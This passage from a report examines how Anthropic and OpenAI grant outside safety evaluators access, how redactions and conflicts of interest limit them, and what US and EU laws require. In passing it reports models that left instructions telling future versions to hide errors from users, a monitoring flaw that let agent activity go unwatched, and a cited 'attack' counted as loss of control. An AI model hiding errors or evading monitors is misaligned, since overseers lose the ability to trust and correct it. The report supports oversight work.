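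As written, these terms are better than those for METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research, from which Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. That report was a separate project, so its heavy redactions don't show how the company will apply the new terms.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The top tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. The tiers protect the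 company from careless newcomers, but they also let it judge an evaluator's first report before deciding whether to expand that evaluator's access.

### The terms at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has sections on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication, but the evaluators' announcements show how much the terms vary.

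The most detailed account is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff were to spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended). They could use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps internal, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI would decide on requests for more access, and Transluce would report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

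Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. If it found behaviour like the Hugging Face attack in such a model, the published report would leave this out, and only the full version, which goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, would include it.

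Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

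The restrictions on Apollo's contact with OpenAI staff matter most for a case study. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, reports that if anyone else approaches the Apollo team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mowshowitz quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

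Under Apollo's terms, an employee could still volunteer something beyond the agreed questions, as several did during the Hugging Face inquiry. But OpenAI would have chosen the employee and might be the only party able to confirm the remark for publication. A formal confirmation is at least more reliable than an anonymous recollection.

METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can question versions of the model saved during training and set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed in October.

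OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they don't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce's announcement supports that argument, since it says that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, warn that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

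### Seven questions to settle in advance

Charnock, who also led the work on access levels AL1 to AL3, published the embedded assessments paper with a different team in September, before any of these agreements. The paper lists seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before an assessment begins.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents, limits on what agents can do, model alignment | All three at first, and more later |
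| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | The same access as employees who do similar work, with a reason for every refusal |
| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after set events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
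| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of them beforehand |
| What does the public get? | Nothing, a notice that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, the government | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government if other routes fail |

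The argument for continuous assessment is that a developer's internal systems change quickly, so a new flaw could appear the week after a team leaves at the end of a six-week assessment. In March METR found that changing a single setting made Anthropic's software misclassify its own agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw highly non-obvious to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

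OpenAI's pilots with Transluce and Apollo both have fixed lengths, but Transluce has a good route for complaints, since it can take disputes over access or redactions to executives and then to the board committee. Transluce also intends to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment, though it and OpenAI have not finalised the details.

### How much access an audit needs

Charnock and colleagues ask for parity with employees, but they do not measure how much each extra piece of access helps. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure this for three tasks. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job, and varied three resources: how far into the model the probe's access went (ℓ), how many queries or transcripts it had (n), and how large it was (p), as a stand-in for computing power. For each combination,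 they recorded the best score any probe achieved, P(ℓ, n, p). If two combinations have the same P, an auditor can substitute one resource for another without doing worse.

One task was to detect lying in four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The score is the probability that the probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

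| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No view of internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for having no access to one internal layer. But each further layer added 0.01 or less, so an auditor with this task would gain little by seeking access to all of them. The results varied by model, and for Mistral's, enough extra transcripts did make up for the missing layers.

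The second task was to estimate a model's fairness gap (the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people). Extra queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while extra access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which an auditor can already see. The third task was to detect a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. With only the final prediction, the probe could do no better than guess, however many queries it had. Access to the model's raw score and internal layers raised the probe's score by about 0.19 on average.

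An evaluator without access to a model's internals should therefore negotiate for more transcripts when measuring its outputs, but shouldn't accept them as a substitute for that access if the worry is that the developer is faking the evidence. The exact numbers deserve less weight because the models in the fairness and manipulation tests were tiny, with five inputs each. None of the tests covered documents or interviews, which are a large part of the dispute between evaluators and developers.

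Even complete access would not fix the lie detectors' poor performance on unfamiliar kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. The lower score means they ranked an honest reply as more suspicious than a lie about a third of the time. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said more generally that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings where the test took place.

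### When the evidence is the secret

The hardest disputes concern facts that reveal a risk and are also worth money to a rival. UA.News mentions an example from OpenAI's own publications, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. Suppose an evaluator traced this behavior to a particular way of rewarding the model. The reward scheme would be the best evidence that the next model might do the same, but it might also help make the model good, and a competitor could copy it.

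Information withheld for security is easier to handle because it stays sensitive only for a limited time. Once Anthropic has fixed the setting that confused its monitoring, an account of the flaw is of little use to an attacker. But a successful training method may stay valuable for years, so a short delay before publication does not protect it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's general solution of showing evaluators the sensitive information and having them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. This works well when the conclusion is clear, but when METR's staff disagree about what the evidence means, as they did over Anthropic's acceleration, readers would want to see the evidence itself.

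Narrowing developers' redaction rights is the obvious first step, and how an agreement defines what may be removed matters more than whether it bans redacting findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo's agreement has such a ban, and Charnock and colleagues want one everywhere. But a developer will seldom give embarrassment as its reason, and an unfavourable finding about training nearly always contains something commercially sensitive. The phrase in Transluce's terms, "other non-public information", covers almost everything an embedded evaluator is there to see.

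An evaluator can also state whether the redactions affect its conclusions, as METR did at the top of its four-company report. Such a statement reveals none of the developer's secrets and helps readers know when to be suspicious. But if the evaluator says something important is missing, readers can't tell whether the hidden material would make them more worried or less. The evaluator could help by naming each conclusion that depends on hidden evidence and giving the conclusion it would have reached without it. METR did something close to this in its May review of Anthropic's risk report, when it said that the report alone would probably not have persuaded it.

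A neutral reviewer, with no stake in the company or the evaluator, could settle the remaining cases by reading the full report and deciding whether each contested passage was really a trade secret. Courts already manage similar conflicts. Charnock and colleagues note that in American patent cases, the other side's experts may inspect a company's source code on secured computers, with every inspection logged and no copies removed. The arrangement at Transluce comes closest to neutral review because a board committee sees the whole report, but the committee's members still have duties to OpenAI's parent foundation.

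The statement about redactions is the easiest of the three remedies to adopt, and every developer should accept it now. A neutral reviewer would help readers more in the worst cases, but only if the reviewer can order publication rather than just advise it.

### Who pays, who chooses and who comes back

In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Like METR, Transluce accepts no fee. OpenAI provides only computing power, equipment and workspace for the pilot. Refusing fees removes one pressure, but donations may not support enough evaluators for every developer. Licensing rules and the threat of lawsuits discourage financial auditors from being too lenient with the companies that pay them, but AI evaluators have no comparable system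 yet.

Goodfire's role shows how hard it can be to tell an outside evaluator from a contractor. It will use its own software to study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. A case study should treat Goodfire's findings as coming from a supplier, even if they are excellent.

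Developers also choose their evaluators, and individual Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to take part. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable grounds, but the same power would let a developer avoid a persistent critic without saying why. Publishing how many people a developer had rejected, and on what grounds, would make that harder.

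Evaluators' fear of not being invited back is harder to remove. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR has acknowledged such pressure in its own work. A multi-year contract that the developer could not end over a critical report would help more than any promise of editorial freedom.

Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting developers with exit clauses that let them withdraw before the evaluator publishes its findings, but this would make matters worse. Suppose ten developers host evaluators and three are about to get bad reports. If those three withdraw, the public will read seven good reports and no bad ones, even though every evaluator was honest. At the very least, an evaluator should be free to announce that a developer has withdrawn.

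Developers who invite evaluators in also take a legal risk. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an embedded evaluator's report. While assessments are voluntary, a developer can avoid creating such evidence by declining them. Charnock and colleagues worry that this will discourage careful companies from taking part. A law requiring every developer to have an assessment would at least expose them all to the same risk.

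### What the law requires

The laws that apply so far mostly require developers to describe their safety practices. Few require an outsider to check them.

| Law or code | Independent review | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None required | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | None required | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
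| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly independent audit | Listed by Charnock and colleagues among regulatory requirements |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators for model tests, with exceptions | Voluntary, in use since 2025 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Audits proposed | Introduced in the House in July 2026, not law |

Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any. They may redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they redact anything, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This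 description resembles METR's statement about redactions, except that the company writes it and need not say whether the missing material would change a reader's mind.

The information most relevant to internal deployment goes only to officials. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request, so an analyst can confirm that the duty exists but can't find out what a company wrote.

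California's incident reporting rules under SB 53 are narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face, because the law defines a critical safety incident around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that a developer's models behaved well. The state sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That is an allegation, but if the case continues, the state could use the lawsuit to demand records that SB 53 does not require.

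New York's RAISE Act follows California's model in most respects. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life. Until the act takes effect, researchers can't infer anything about a company from the lack of a New York filing.

Illinois goes further on outside checks. SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with its section on safety frameworks. The auditor checks whether the company met its duties under that section, not whether its models are safe. A company that follows a modest framework could therefore pass, while one that falls short of a more ambitious framework could fail. Researchers should confirm when the audit duty begins before they treat a missing audit as a breach.

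The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring outside tests of the models themselves. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. They send their full safety frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish at most summaries, with sensitive commercial information removed, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Act behind the code is binding, and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to begin in August 2026.

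The FRONTIER Act has been before the House since 23 July 2026. Its full title mentions independent evaluation and national transparency, and Goyal and colleagues cite it as an example of proposed audit requirements. The White House has preferred its voluntary accord, which doesn't specify how outside reviews should work. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
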